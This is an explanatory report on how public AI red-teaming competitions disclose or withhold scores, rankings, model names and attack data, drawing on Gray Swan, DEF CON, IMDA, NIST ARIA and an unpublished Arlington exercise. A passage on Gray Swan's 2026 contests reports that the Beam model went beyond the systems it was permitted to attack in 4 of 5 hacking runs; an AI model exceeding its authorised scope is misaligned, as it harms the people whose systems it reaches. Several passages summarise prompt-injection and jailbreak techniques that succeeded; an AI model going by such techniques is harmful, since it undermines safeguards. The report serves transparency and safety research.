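# Undisclosed scores and rankings in public AI safety competitions

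## What can a safety competition disclose, and to whom?

An AI safety competition is an event, open to outside entrants, that scores people or systems on finding, preventing or measuring unsafe AI behaviour. Sponsors pay for it, and entrants compete for money, recognition and sometimes a job interview. In spring 2025, Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, ran the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and offered $171,800 in prizes. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company opened its largest contest yet in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes.

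When a safety competition closes, the organiser has a record of who tried what, against which system, and with what result. Outsiders often see only part of this record. A withheld result is one that the organiser has but does not publish, either temporarily or permanently.

### The kinds of competition

Most of the argument is about red teaming competitions, in which entrants deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The target system is the AI model, or the product built on it, that entrants attack or evaluate. In Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, entrants hid instructions in material such as web pages and forum posts, hoping to hijack an AI agent (a model that can browse and take actions on a user's behalf) when it read them.

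In attack-and-defence tournaments, teams compete as both attackers and defenders. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes how Amazon funded ten university teams, five to build automated attackers and five to build safe AI assistants, and set them against each other. In AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, a smaller event, each team does both.

Other organisers give prizes for new tests or research. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It received nearly a hundred submissions, and eight winners shared $250,000, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Entrants in this kind of competition don't attack any system, and the judges' marks and the losing entries are most of what the organiser can withhold.

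Stanford's AI Measurement Science (AIMS) group ran a prediction contest, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, from September to November 2026. Entrants wrote code that estimates the probability that a given AI system answered a given question correctly. The score is the squared gap between that probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better, and code that always returns 0.5 scores 0.25. The organisers ran the code on recorded answers that they had never released. These answers formed a hidden test set, meaning test items that entrants never see and on which the final score depends. Some withholding is part of the design because anyone who had the answers could copy them.

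### One contest from registration to report

Suppose an organiser wants to know how easily AI agents leak customer records. Four companies lend it five target systems, two of them not yet on the market. (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, reports that several of the 22 models in that event were pre-release.) The organiser labels each system with the name of a bird, so entrants see only Heron, Plover and so on. The list matching labels to models is sensitive even before anyone registers. Blinding means hiding the identity of target systems from entrants while the event runs. The organiser can still decide whether to reveal afterwards which models they were.

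A competition that reports its number of participants needs to define "participant", because many people who sign up never play. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports 504 registrants and 217 active players in a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Zindi's page for *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) lists 1,219 people as joined and 295 as active, while the closing announcement on the same page gives 320 participants.

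An attempt is one try by an entrant against a target system, and a submission is an attempt that the entrant sends in for judging. Entrants usually make many attempts before they submit one. In a three-week Gray Swan contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded with 8,648 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The researchers had removed duplicates from these figures, and an organiser can choose whether to disclose that it has done so.

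The judge may be a person, a program or another AI model. In most of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues used, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. The reply had to score above 7 to pass. In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, AI judges gave entrants instant verdicts, which entrants could appeal to human experts. So an organiser also ends up with rejected submissions, appeals and judging rules.

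A leaderboard is a table that ranks entrants or target systems by the points awarded for accepted submissions. It can be live during the event or final. Live standings can change after the competition closes. Stanford AIMS reviews the top entries by hand before confirming its ranking, and it leaves out any top-ten team that declines to release its code.

By the time the imaginary organiser sits down to write the final report, it has all of this:

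| Item | In the imaginary contest | What it would tell an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 900 accounts | How far the publicity reached |
| Active entrants | 300 people with at least one attempt | How many people really attacked |
| Attempts | 40,000 | How much pressure the systems faced |
| Judged submissions | 10,000, of which 1,000 succeeded | How often an entrant's claim of success held up |
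| Scores | Points for each entrant, a success rate for each system | How well each did, and by what margin |
| Ranks | 1 to 300 for entrants, 1 to 5 for systems | The order, without the margins |
| Names of target systems | Five models from four companies | Whose product did well or badly |
| Attack texts | 1,000 that succeeded, 39,000 others | How to repeat an attack, or defend against it |

Disclosing a rank is different from disclosing a score, because a rank can suggest a gap in scores that does not exist. Gray Swan (2025) reported that the top five entrants in the spring 2025 contest all finished with 924 successful attacks, and only speed separated first place from fifth.

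### Attack success rate

The figure that most reports lead with is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by a stated total:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ total attacks counted

Suppose entrants made 8,000 attempts against Heron and 160 succeeded. Heron's attack success rate is then 2 per cent of attempts, and a lower rate means a more robust system. If those attempts produced 2,000 submissions, the rate is 8 per cent of submissions, so the figure means little unless the organiser says whether it is a share of attempts or of submissions.

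The numerator also needs care. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge deemed successful. It distinguishes the judge's verdict from whether the system's response really was undesirable, and describes judges as often highly imperfect stand-ins for that question. Heron's count of 160 successes therefore depends on the judge and the rules it applied. If an organiser publishes the 2 per cent without the judging rules, readers cannot tell what counted as a success.

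### Published, anonymised, delayed, shared or private

The organiser has five options for each item in the table. It can publish the item in full, for example by naming the model code-named Heron and giving its score of 2 per cent. It can anonymise the item by publishing the score under a number or code name, as in "Heron, 2 per cent". It can impose an embargo, a fixed delay between the event and publication. It can share the item with selected parties, for instance by sending Heron's maker every attack that worked on Heron. Or it can keep the item private.

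One event can combine several of these options. After its spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan published a success rate for all 22 target systems, named 15 of them, identified the other seven only by the names of stars and constellations "upon lab request", and gave the sponsoring labs the full set of attacks. It had also told entrants to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the contest closed. The contest rules don't include a reason for the 30-day period, and the results page doesn't include the labs' reasons for requesting anonymity. Microsoft, by contrast, released the attacks from one of its own contests as a public dataset, described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). Kahn reports that Gray Swan also runs closed arenas for AI companies, sometimes with the models' safeguards off, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

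Blinding and anonymised results both involve code names, but blinding hides the models' identities from entrants during the event, while anonymising hides them from readers afterwards. Dziemian and colleagues only blinded entrants. They shuffled the code names separately for each entrant, which they say was to reduce selection bias in which models people chose to attack, and then published the rates of all 13 models by name. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) did something similar in January 2026 at an invitation-only event for more than 80 red teamers from 14 countries. It did not tell them which of two underlying models they were attacking in their regional language, but its report names both models (IMDA, 2026).

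Organisers do not fully control what is disclosed, because entrants can publish too. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* reports that every team in Amazon's 2026 tournament is to publish a research paper on its methods and findings. Embargoes on entrants, such as Gray Swan's 30-day one, exist because entrants already have copies of the attacks they wrote.

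### Scores for entrants and scores for target systems

A red-teaming contest produces two scoreboards from the same log, one for entrants and one for the models they attack. When an entrant breaks a model, the entrant's score goes up and the model's record gets worse. The two scoreboards have different owners with different things at stake, and an organiser can easily publish one without the other.

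Leaderboard scores and attack success rates count different events. Under Gray Swan's spring 2025 rules, an entrant earned leaderboard credit only once for making a given model misbehave in a given way, while the models' attack success rates were total successes divided by total attempts. A success rate can also be calculated for an entrant, and a high rate is good for the entrant but bad for the target system. Under the rules of its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, the mobile operators' association GSMA breaks ties between entrants by dividing successful submissions by total submissions.

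A public rank is almost a credential for an entrant. The top ten in spring 2025 won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI as well as prize money. The results list them by user name, and some of the names are obvious pseudonyms. This suits people who want credit without linking their legal name to their skill at breaking AI systems. A published score is also a claim about the product of the company behind a target system, and whether it helps or hurts that company depends on which other systems are in the table.

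### Who wants what

Governments have been the most explicit about their interest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will receive data from the event, including attack strategies, and use them to improve its own security tests. It adds that comparing models in this way can help inform users about the risks of the models they might adopt. A buyer, such as a bank choosing a model for its customer-service agent, needs model names and comparable success rates but has little use for the attack texts.

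The public has a broader claim to disclosure, because even people who never read an attack text have reason to ask whether the AI systems around them failed. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue that most people able to test AI systems expertly and at scale work for the AI companies, and that open exercises run with public bodies bring in a wider range of testers and serve the public interest better. But one of the three exercises they present had an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", and they do not explain why it stayed undisclosed.

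Tested companies want the attacks because they show what to fix. It is reasonable to infer that these companies also want to avoid a bad score in public. Sponsors want something for their money, which might be data, better tests or goodwill. Entrants want fair judging, their prizes and credit for their work. The organiser needs all of them to come back for the next event, so it has to consider what each would object to.

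In practice, one organization often has several of these roles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored the spring 2025 contest and had models in it. UK AISI was the main sponsor, supplied judges, could use the findings in its own research and offered interviews to the winners. Kahn reports that Gray Swan also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release. This gives Gray Swan a commercial reason to agree when those companies ask for discretion, which is a reason to look closely at what it leaves out, but it does not show that the relationship caused any particular omission.

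Organisers and outside observers give four main reasons for withholding information. The first is reputation, since a company may refuse to lend a model if a poor score will be published under its name. The second is gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. This may become easier when people can see the test items or watch their score change. The third is misuse, because an attack text that helps a defender can also help a criminal. The fourth is the effect on entrants, since showing the number of participants or a live leaderboard may change who enters, how hard they try and what they attack. A single decision can serve more than one of these purposes. For example, code names during an event spread attackers' effort more evenly and also spare a company some attention, though Dziemian and colleagues gave only the first as their reason.

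## How much do public AI safety competitions publish?

Most organisers publish only part of their results. Some publish nearly all of them, as Microsoft did with its attack dataset and Dziemian and colleagues did with their named success rates. A US government exercise in October 2024 found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, but its report has never been published.

The table is ordered roughly from most published to least. "Not found" means the sources for an event contain neither the item nor any mention of it being withheld, so it may be public elsewhere or may never have existed. "Stated withheld" means someone involved has said the item exists and is not public.

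| Event | Entrant count | Entrant scores | Entrant ranking | Names of target systems | Attack data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, January 2026 | More than 80 | Points on a live scoreboard | Live scoreboard | Both underlying models named | Success rates by type of attack, with examples | 5 months to the full report |
| Amazon Nova AI Challenge, first edition | 10 university teams | Tournament results in the organisers' paper | Attackers and defenders ranked separately | Five teams' assistants, all built on one Amazon model | Methods in the teams' papers | Paper dated 2025 |
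| Concordia Contest, 2024 | 197 people, 25 final teams | Not found (full report promised) | Top three, plus two honourable mentions | Five entrants' agents named | None (entrants did not attack anything) | About 3 months to the results page |
| ARIA pilot, autumn 2024 | 457 people enrolled | Not found | Top 30 went forward; list not found | Letters in the example scores | Release planned; dataset not found | About 13 months |
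| Gray Swan prompt-injection rounds, 2026 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Gray Swan IPI Black, October–November 2026 | Not found | Not found | Not found | One model, named by its maker | Not found | Results not found |
| Arlington exercise, October 2024 | About 40, from press reports | Not found | Not found | Four, from press reports | Stated withheld; the press gave a total and some examples | Report never published |

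### What the fuller reports contain

IMDA published the results of its January 2026 challenge in two stages, and the first could easily mislead if read alone. Entrants had three hours to extract secret strings from seven simulated apps, working half the time in English and half in a regional language. The early release, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), gave three general observations and a comparison between languages. One participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to make an app leak its secret in English, but got the secret immediately in Khmer with one simple question.

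IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), published in June, gives the full results, with success rates as a share of all attempts. Attacks that exploited gaps between languages worked 59 per cent of the time in regional languages and 48 per cent in English. For attacks that exploited how a model splits text into fragments, the figures were 53 and 22 per cent. Attacks that used social or cultural cues did better in English, at 38 per cent, than in regional languages, at 26. A fourth type, which framed a request so that the app put the user's instructions above its own rules, worked about equally often in both (47 and 46 per cent). Overall, the apps were weaker in regional languages, but much less uniformly than the Khmer example suggested.

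The regional rates are averages over all the countries, so readers can't tell from them which language was weakest. Each country got one of two underlying models, AI Singapore's SEA-LION or Google's Gemma, but the rates combine results from both, so they don't show which did better.

IMDA ran a live scoreboard for entrants. Each challenge lost value as more people solved it, so scores depended partly on speed. IMDA reports that everyone solved at least one challenge in each language and that only six people solved all seven in both. Its figures for the number of entrants don't quite match. It says that each of 14 partner institutes was to nominate five people, which would make 70, but also that more than 80 took part.

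IMDA also published an evaluation report on its first challenge, which it ran with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI systems. In late 2024, people from nine countries took part and tested models for harmful stereotypes. Kennedy and colleagues write that the event produced data for building new tests, which suggests that one reason for a government to publish is that other people can use the material.

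For Amazon's competition, the organisers published a paper that includes tournament results, and the university teams published separate papers. In every scored tournament, each of five attacking bots held 200 conversations with each of five defending assistants, for a total of 5,000. A program checked the assistants' code for security flaws. If it found none, three human experts decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with a malicious request.

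Amazon ranks teams by adjusted scores. If an attacking bot succeeds in 100 of its 200 conversations with one assistant, its raw success rate is 50 per cent, but Amazon lowers the score if the successful attacks resemble one another. Amazon also cuts a defender's score sharply if its assistant becomes less useful, because an assistant that refused every request would otherwise win. Readers therefore can't tell from the final score alone how often a team's attacks or defences worked.

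*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* explains why Amazon hid two things from the teams during the event. Amazon shuffled the teams' IDs for every tournament because it wanted methods that work broadly, not ones tailored to a particular rival. It built a new model for the defenders because attackers would soon have recognised a public one and could then have studied its internals. Since a team knew its opponents only by code during the matches, it can name them in its own paper only if it later finds out who they were.

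### Winners without scores

The Concordia Contest tested how well AI agents cooperate and involved no attacks. Entrants built the agents out of language models, and the organisers put them into simulated scenarios. The Cooperative AI Foundation ran the contest with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, as part of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's results page, *Concordia Contest*, lists 197 participants, 878 submission attempts and 25 teams in the final evaluation. It names the winners of the first three places and two honourable mentions, along with their agents, but doesn't give their scores or rank the other 20 finalists.

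The organisers must have had scores, because they report that 15 of the 25 final agents beat the best of their own baseline agents. The winner was presumably among the 15, but the organisers do not report the margins.

There is no recorded reason for leaving out the scores. The most likely explanation is timing, since the organisers promised on the page to submit a full report to NeurIPS 2025. They also describe building a community of researchers as the contest's primary goal, and a list of winners serves that goal well enough without scores. Neither explanation depends on anyone wanting to keep the scores secret, so the table has "not found" for this item.

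### Gray Swan's contests in 2026

Gray Swan now repeats its contest on prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. The results of the 2025 round are public. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five later rounds, in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It describes the harms that entrants tried to cause, such as leaking private data, destroying files and making unintended payments. Its text doesn't include the number of entrants or a success rate for any of these rounds, and it doesn't mention anyone withholding these figures. The organizers may have had too little time to write a full paper on each round, since some were only a month apart, but this is a guess.

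Gray Swan's $300,000 contest, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Black, is too recent to judge. Kahn reported on it the day it opened, 20 October 2026, and Reflection describes the three-week event in the present tense, so neither account could contain the outcome. By early December, the contest had been over for less than a month. IMDA took five months to publish its full report, so a gap this short does not suggest suppression.

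Reflection did disclose that it was co-sponsoring IPI Black and that Beam was a target, before it could know how Beam would do. If the organiser later publishes scores under code names, readers will still know that one of the names refers to Beam, which limits how much anonymity can protect the company.

The same report gives more detail about Gray Swan's private tests of Beam. In one, Beam could finish a hacking exercise only by going beyond the systems it had permission to attack. Beam went beyond them in 4 of 5 runs. Reflection published this unflattering result in a document introducing its product. Readers can therefore learn more about a model from a private test than from a public contest, if the model's maker publishes the results.

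Organisers also release findings in interviews. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn about the company's first contest, in September 2024. Contestants often broke open-source models from Chinese labs within minutes, he said, but needed many hours of attempts to break models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This roughly ranks groups of developers, but readers of the interview have no table of scores to check it against. Fredrikson's figure of about 15,000 people in Gray Swan's community needs similar care, because it counts members of a channel on the chat service Discord, not contest entrants.

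### What NIST promised and published from the ARIA pilot

Outsiders have to guess what the organisers of the events covered so far meant to publish. Before its pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, wrote down what it intended to publish.

Organisations lent AI applications to NIST for testing. In September and October 2024, members of the public attacked some of these applications online, in a stage that Humane Intelligence ran with NIST. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 did. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for real dangers. For example, entrants tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, because an application that fails to withhold spoilers may also fail to withhold dangerous information.

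In the draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* from June 2024, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues promised a report "identifying all ARIA 0.1 participants by name", where the participants are the teams that submitted applications. Under the plan, those teams could not advertise that they had taken part or make claims about their performance. The plan doesn't explain either rule, but a likely purpose of the second is to stop companies from presenting a government test as a government endorsement.

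That December, NIST also said it planned to anonymise the conversations between people and applications and release them after each series of tests (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024, *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*).

The pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), came out in November 2025, about 13 months after the online attacks ended. Its abstract gives totals of five organisations and seven applications. Kennedy and colleagues write that the online entrants attacked three models. Neither source reconciles these figures.

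The scores in NIST (2025), the full text of that report, are on a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher means riskier. The appendix has three examples:

- Application A, a travel guide, scored 2.88.
- Application B, the television guide, scored 4.29.
- Application C, a meal planner, scored 6.30.

A reader who knows which five organisations took part still cannot tell whose application was C. NIST also warns that the three scores are not comparable, because each comes from a different application doing a different task. A high score also does not mean that people found the application easy to break. Application C scored 6.30 with a set of scripted prompts but 3.39 with human red teamers.

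The report also gives totals from the people who labelled the conversations. After calibration, they recorded 49 guardrail violations and 218 cases without one, so about 18 per cent of these judgements were violations. The totals combine the applications, so they don't show how often a particular one failed.

It is unclear whether NIST has released the conversations. The programme's web page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists planning documents, software and a workshop recording, but no dataset of conversations. The page also omits the pilot report, which NIST did publish, so the dataset's absence is only weak evidence that it isn't public.

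These sources also leave out the online entrants' individual results, which must have existed because the organisers used them to choose people for a second event.

### The unpublished report from Arlington

The second event took place in Arlington, Virginia, in late October 2024, alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. It is the one clear case of non-publication in this group. Most of what the public knows about it comes from an August 2025 WIRED story, which The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises.

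By that account, around 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking four systems: Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Entrants who wrote to Llama in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati could get information about joining terrorist groups. Other systems revealed personal data or helped with cyberattacks.

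Entrants also used NIST's list of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, to organise their attacks and then judged how useful the list was. The Decoder reports that some of the list's categories were too vague to use. An unpublished report therefore contained criticism of NIST's work as well as of four companies' products.

The number 139 is hard to interpret without the report. It comes without the number of attempts, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate, and it isn't broken down by which of the four systems was attacked. Depending on how the organisers counted, it could include trivial attacks as well as serious ones, or several variants of one trick.

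A participant's blog on Williams College's website supports the main facts. The post *Red Teaming*, written while the online stage was still running, called the exercise "NIST-ARIA" and said some entrants would go on to an event at CAMLIS. A later post, *Red Teaming 2*, describes how entrants worked together at that event to attack four systems. The writer met people there from NIST, other parts of the US government, Microsoft and Meta. According to the post, the organisers invited the top 30 of more than 500 online entrants, whereas Kennedy and colleagues' paper gives the total as 457.

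The same person later wrote, in *unofficial publication*, that "the report we wrote" never came out. This is first-hand evidence that a report existed and documented the entrants' attacks. The post only hints at why the report was withheld, adding that this was in January 2025 and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions".

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member told the magazine that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One anonymous participant suspected resistance to topics related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The Decoder also mentions a theory that the government had turned its attention to AI-enabled weapons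 of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

The political explanation fits the timing, and more than one person gave it. The word "incoming" implies that officials held the report back before the new administration took office on 20 January 2025. If so, they were anticipating trouble and didn't need an order from the new administration. But the sources are anonymous and no document is public. The former staff member's remark also suggests an older reluctance that one election can't explain.

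In July 2025 the administration's AI action plan called for the kind of red teaming that the Arlington group had done, so the administration did not object to red teaming itself. But the plan also asked NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from its risk framework, which fits the suspicion that the topics were the problem. In November 2025 NIST published the ARIA pilot report, which covers red teaming from the same programme. That report is about spoilers, recipes and travel directions, and its example scores don't identify who submitted each application, so it is much easier to publish than a list of ways to get terrorist recruitment advice from a named company's model.

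There may also have been other motives for withholding the report. The four companies had an interest in keeping working attacks on their products private, and NIST had an interest in avoiding public criticism of its own framework. These motives are inferred from what each party stood to lose. The Decoder's summary of WIRED's reporting contains no indication that a company asked for the report to stay private.

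The organisers have since described the exercise in public but left out most of the names. Kennedy and colleagues, several of them from Humane Intelligence, presented their paper at the 2025 CAMLIS conference, after WIRED had linked the exercise to NIST. They still do not name the government partner, they refer to the companies only as "four AI model owners", and they do not give the figure of 139. They do describe the rules in some detail. Companies applied to take part, the entrants worked in two teams, and the attacks covered six categories of risk.

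This anonymity hides very little, because the same paper names NIST as the partner in the online stage and thanks "our colleagues at NIST" at the end. It also thanks partners "who have chosen to remain anonymous", so at least some of those involved chose not to be named, though the paper doesn't explain why.

### How common is withholding?

Four of the seven rows in the table describe events with published findings, one describes an event with none, and the two Gray Swan rows are unresolved. Total withholding is therefore one case in seven, or one in eleven if the five Gray Swan rounds of 2026 count separately. Because the proportion depends so much on what counts as an event, neither figure is much use as an estimate of how often organisers withhold all their findings.

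Partial publication is common. The Concordia and ARIA organisers both had scores, which they needed to select people, but neither the Concordia results page nor the appendix to NIST's pilot report includes them. Fuller publications also have gaps, such as IMDA's success rates, which do not separate two models. Organisers rarely explain what they leave out. Amazon gave reasons for what it hid from entrants during the tournaments, but no organiser has given reasons for the items missing from Concordia's results page or for the Arlington report.

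Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes similar variation in how much organisations publish about red teaming generally, including work inside companies. Some organisations shared specific examples of risky behaviour, and others considered their findings "too sensitive" to publish.

A sample like this one probably understates secrecy, because events that publish their results are easier to find. Suppose 80 of 100 events published something and 20 published nothing. If a search finds 95 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second, it finds 76 events that published something and 5 that didn't. Events that published nothing would then appear to make up about 6 per cent of the total instead of 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the estimate will be too low whenever a search finds a smaller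 share of the events that published nothing.

The distortion is smaller for fully open contests than for events that recruit by invitation, such as the Arlington exercise. An organiser that wants hundreds of strangers to enter has to advertise, and the advertisement usually stays online even if the results are never published. Private contests, such as those in Gray Swan's closed arenas, may leave no public trace, but they fall outside the definition of a public competition.

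Suppressing a report can draw attention to it, because a suppressed report makes a better news story than a published one. The Arlington exercise is now better known than many contests that released their results. But that depended on a participant writing about it, several people talking to WIRED, and a team of organisers presenting a paper a year later. A smaller event that interested no journalists could have withheld its report without anyone outside noticing.

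## Why do tested companies ask not to be named?

Companies have said very little in public about why they want their names kept off results. Most of the evidence comes from organisers who negotiated with them, and the frankest account is AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. AI Village is a group of machine-learning specialists who run events at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In August 2023 it held the Generative Red Team Challenge there with Humane Intelligence and SeedAI.

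### The bargain at DEF CON

When AI Village began planning in 2022, its first list of requirements included a disclosure process that the companies could accept, but not anonymity for the models. The precedent for this process was a lab at DEF CON where hackers test medical devices. They tell the maker about a flaw before anyone else, and once the maker has fixed it, they can write about it and take the credit. AI Village also wanted entrants to work on locked-down laptops, so that they would be less tempted to publish early.

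A few companies showed interest. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people began posting harmful answers from it and from other companies' models online without warning the companies first. AI Village says the companies then lost all interest, because even an offer to coordinate disclosure looked like an attempt to join in. The organisers' friends inside the companies understood the idea, but "the lawyers and communications people did not". By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel.

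A successful trial at the South by Southwest festival in March and interest from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which liked the project, revived the event. The companies became much more interested, though none had made a firm commitment by the end of March. Because the White House was going to announce the event, each company's top leadership had to agree. By the end of the negotiations, the organisers had accepted two further conditions: the models would be anonymised, and disclosure would wait until six months after the convention, under a process like the one for CVEs, the public catalogue of known security flaws.

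The delay gives a company a limited time to fix what the entrants found, but AI Village mentions no end date for the anonymity. The companies therefore got more protection than is customary in software security, where a delay is normal but an ordinary CVE entry names the affected product.

AI Village does not record which company asked for which condition, or what reason it gave. But the resistance came from lawyers and communications staff after months of bad publicity, so fear of embarrassment is the most likely reason. Tom Bonner of the security firm HiddenLayer gave a harsher explanation in an Associated Press report in Fortune. Speaking of attacks on AI systems, he said that without regulation, "people can sweep things under the rug at the moment and they're doing ...".

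It is less clear that anonymity persuaded the companies. Their interest had already returned after the trial and the White House's involvement, and nobody can know whether they would have signed without anonymity.

The companies took part publicly. The announcement on 4 May 2023 listed Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability as model vendors, and Cohere and Meta joined later, bringing the total to eight. The entrants also attacked eight models. Each company could take public credit for submitting to the test, while an outsider guessing which company had made a given model would be right about one time in eight. AI Village remarks that having so many models made anonymity workable. It also depended on every company staying anonymous, because if seven had put their names to their results, readers could have worked out the eighth.

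### Eight models without labels

The organisers published their report in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main parts. In two and a half days, 2,244 people produced more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, including cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights.

The analysts wrote that having eight models "did pose a challenge with analysis of results". Earlier red teaming had mostly focused on a couple of identified models, but these conversations were not labeled by vendor. The systems also differed, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied a model with extra layers of safety software.

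Suppose two of the eight were bare research models that gave way in 40 per cent of conversations, and the other six were filtered products that gave way in 5 per cent. With equal numbers of conversations, the overall rate would be about 14 per cent, which is far from the actual rate for any of the eight. Analysts could report the two groups separately if they had labels, but without them they have only the average.

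So the analysts studied the models as a group and reported mainly on methods of attack. Asking a model to play a role, asking it to write a story, and sounding like an authority all worked well. The models' replies were mostly about as harmful as what the user wrote, and they did not push aggressive users further. Findings like these can help someone design safeguards, but they can't help a buyer choose between Cohere and Google.

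Companies may have asked for anonymity because the systems they lent were not comparable, which is a more respectable motive than embarrassment. In a table with names, a company that lent a research model would probably have looked worse than a rival that lent a filtered product, because of what each chose to lend. This is an inference, since AI Village does not report that any company made this argument. A short description of each system next to its name would also have dealt with the problem.

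Cohere and Google both had models in the challenge, and the report's authors included people from both companies. Every partner, including the companies, received the report before publication. The authors describe their analysis as independent. It may well have been, but readers who don't know which company made each model cannot check whether Cohere or Google did well.

### Blinding can end when the contest ends

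Organizers can justify hiding names from entrants without citing a company's reputation. In September 2024 Gray Swan held its first contest, the Jailbreaking Championship, with $40,000 in prizes. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its maker tried to prevent.) Entrants attacked 25 models, which were shown under code names and in a different random order for each person. Gray Swan said it wanted a "double-blind" security leaderboard, a term from drug trials in which neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who got the drug.

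Gray Swan wanted to rank the models by how hard they were to break, and it started timing them all at the same moment. Visible names could have distorted that ranking badly. Suppose two models are equally strong, and each attacker has a 1 per cent chance per hour of breaking either one. If a famous name draws 200 attackers, that model's chance of remaining unbroken for the first hour is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. The other model, with 20 attackers, has a chance of about 82 per cent. The famous model would look far weaker only because more people attacked it.

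Prizes could have skewed the ranking in another way. Gray Swan offered a prize for the first break of each model, worth $1,000 for each of the first 20 models broken and $2,000 for each of the last five. Entrants who could see the names would have had a reason to start with models that had a reputation for weakness.

Fairness justifies code names only while a contest is running. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names from entrants, then named all 13 afterwards. Gray Swan now routinely does the same. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, describes its contests as "evaluating models anonymously". Yet for the contest that ended on 27 November 2026, it names both the hardest of 24 models to break (GPT-6.1 Terra, broken in 0.3 per cent of attempts) and the easiest (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, broken in 11.4 per cent).

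### Who were Spica and Arcturus?

Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* still lists seven of the models from its spring 2025 contest under code names, such as Model Spica and Model Arcturus. The only explanation on record is that labs requested it.

A natural suspicion is that the labs were hiding bad scores. The leaderboard gives this little support:

| Models, ranked from hardest to easiest to break | Attack success rate (share of chats) |
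|---|---|
| 1st to 8th: all named, all from Anthropic or OpenAI | 1.45 to 2.58 per cent |
| 9th to 18th: seven code-named, three named | 2.99 to 4.62 per cent |
| 19th to 22nd: all named, from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral | 4.74 to 6.48 per cent |

Meta and Mistral may have had no say in whether they were named, because anyone can download their last-place models. OpenAI is a better test of whether labs use anonymity to hide bad scores. It co-sponsored the contest, and its o3-mini-high appears by name with a worse score than any of the seven code-named models. The labs may also have asked for anonymity before they saw any scores, to guard against a bad result rather than to hide one, but Gray Swan does not say when they asked.

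Some companies may also have wanted anonymity because their models were not yet on the market, and a leaderboard could reveal an upcoming product. That would justify a code name only until the release date. Entrants had broken OpenAI's o3 by 4 April 2025, OpenAI released it on 16 April, and the leaderboard lists it under its own name. If the seven code names were first used to hide unreleased models, someone must also have decided not to replace them later, and no reason for that decision is public.

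### How well the code names hold

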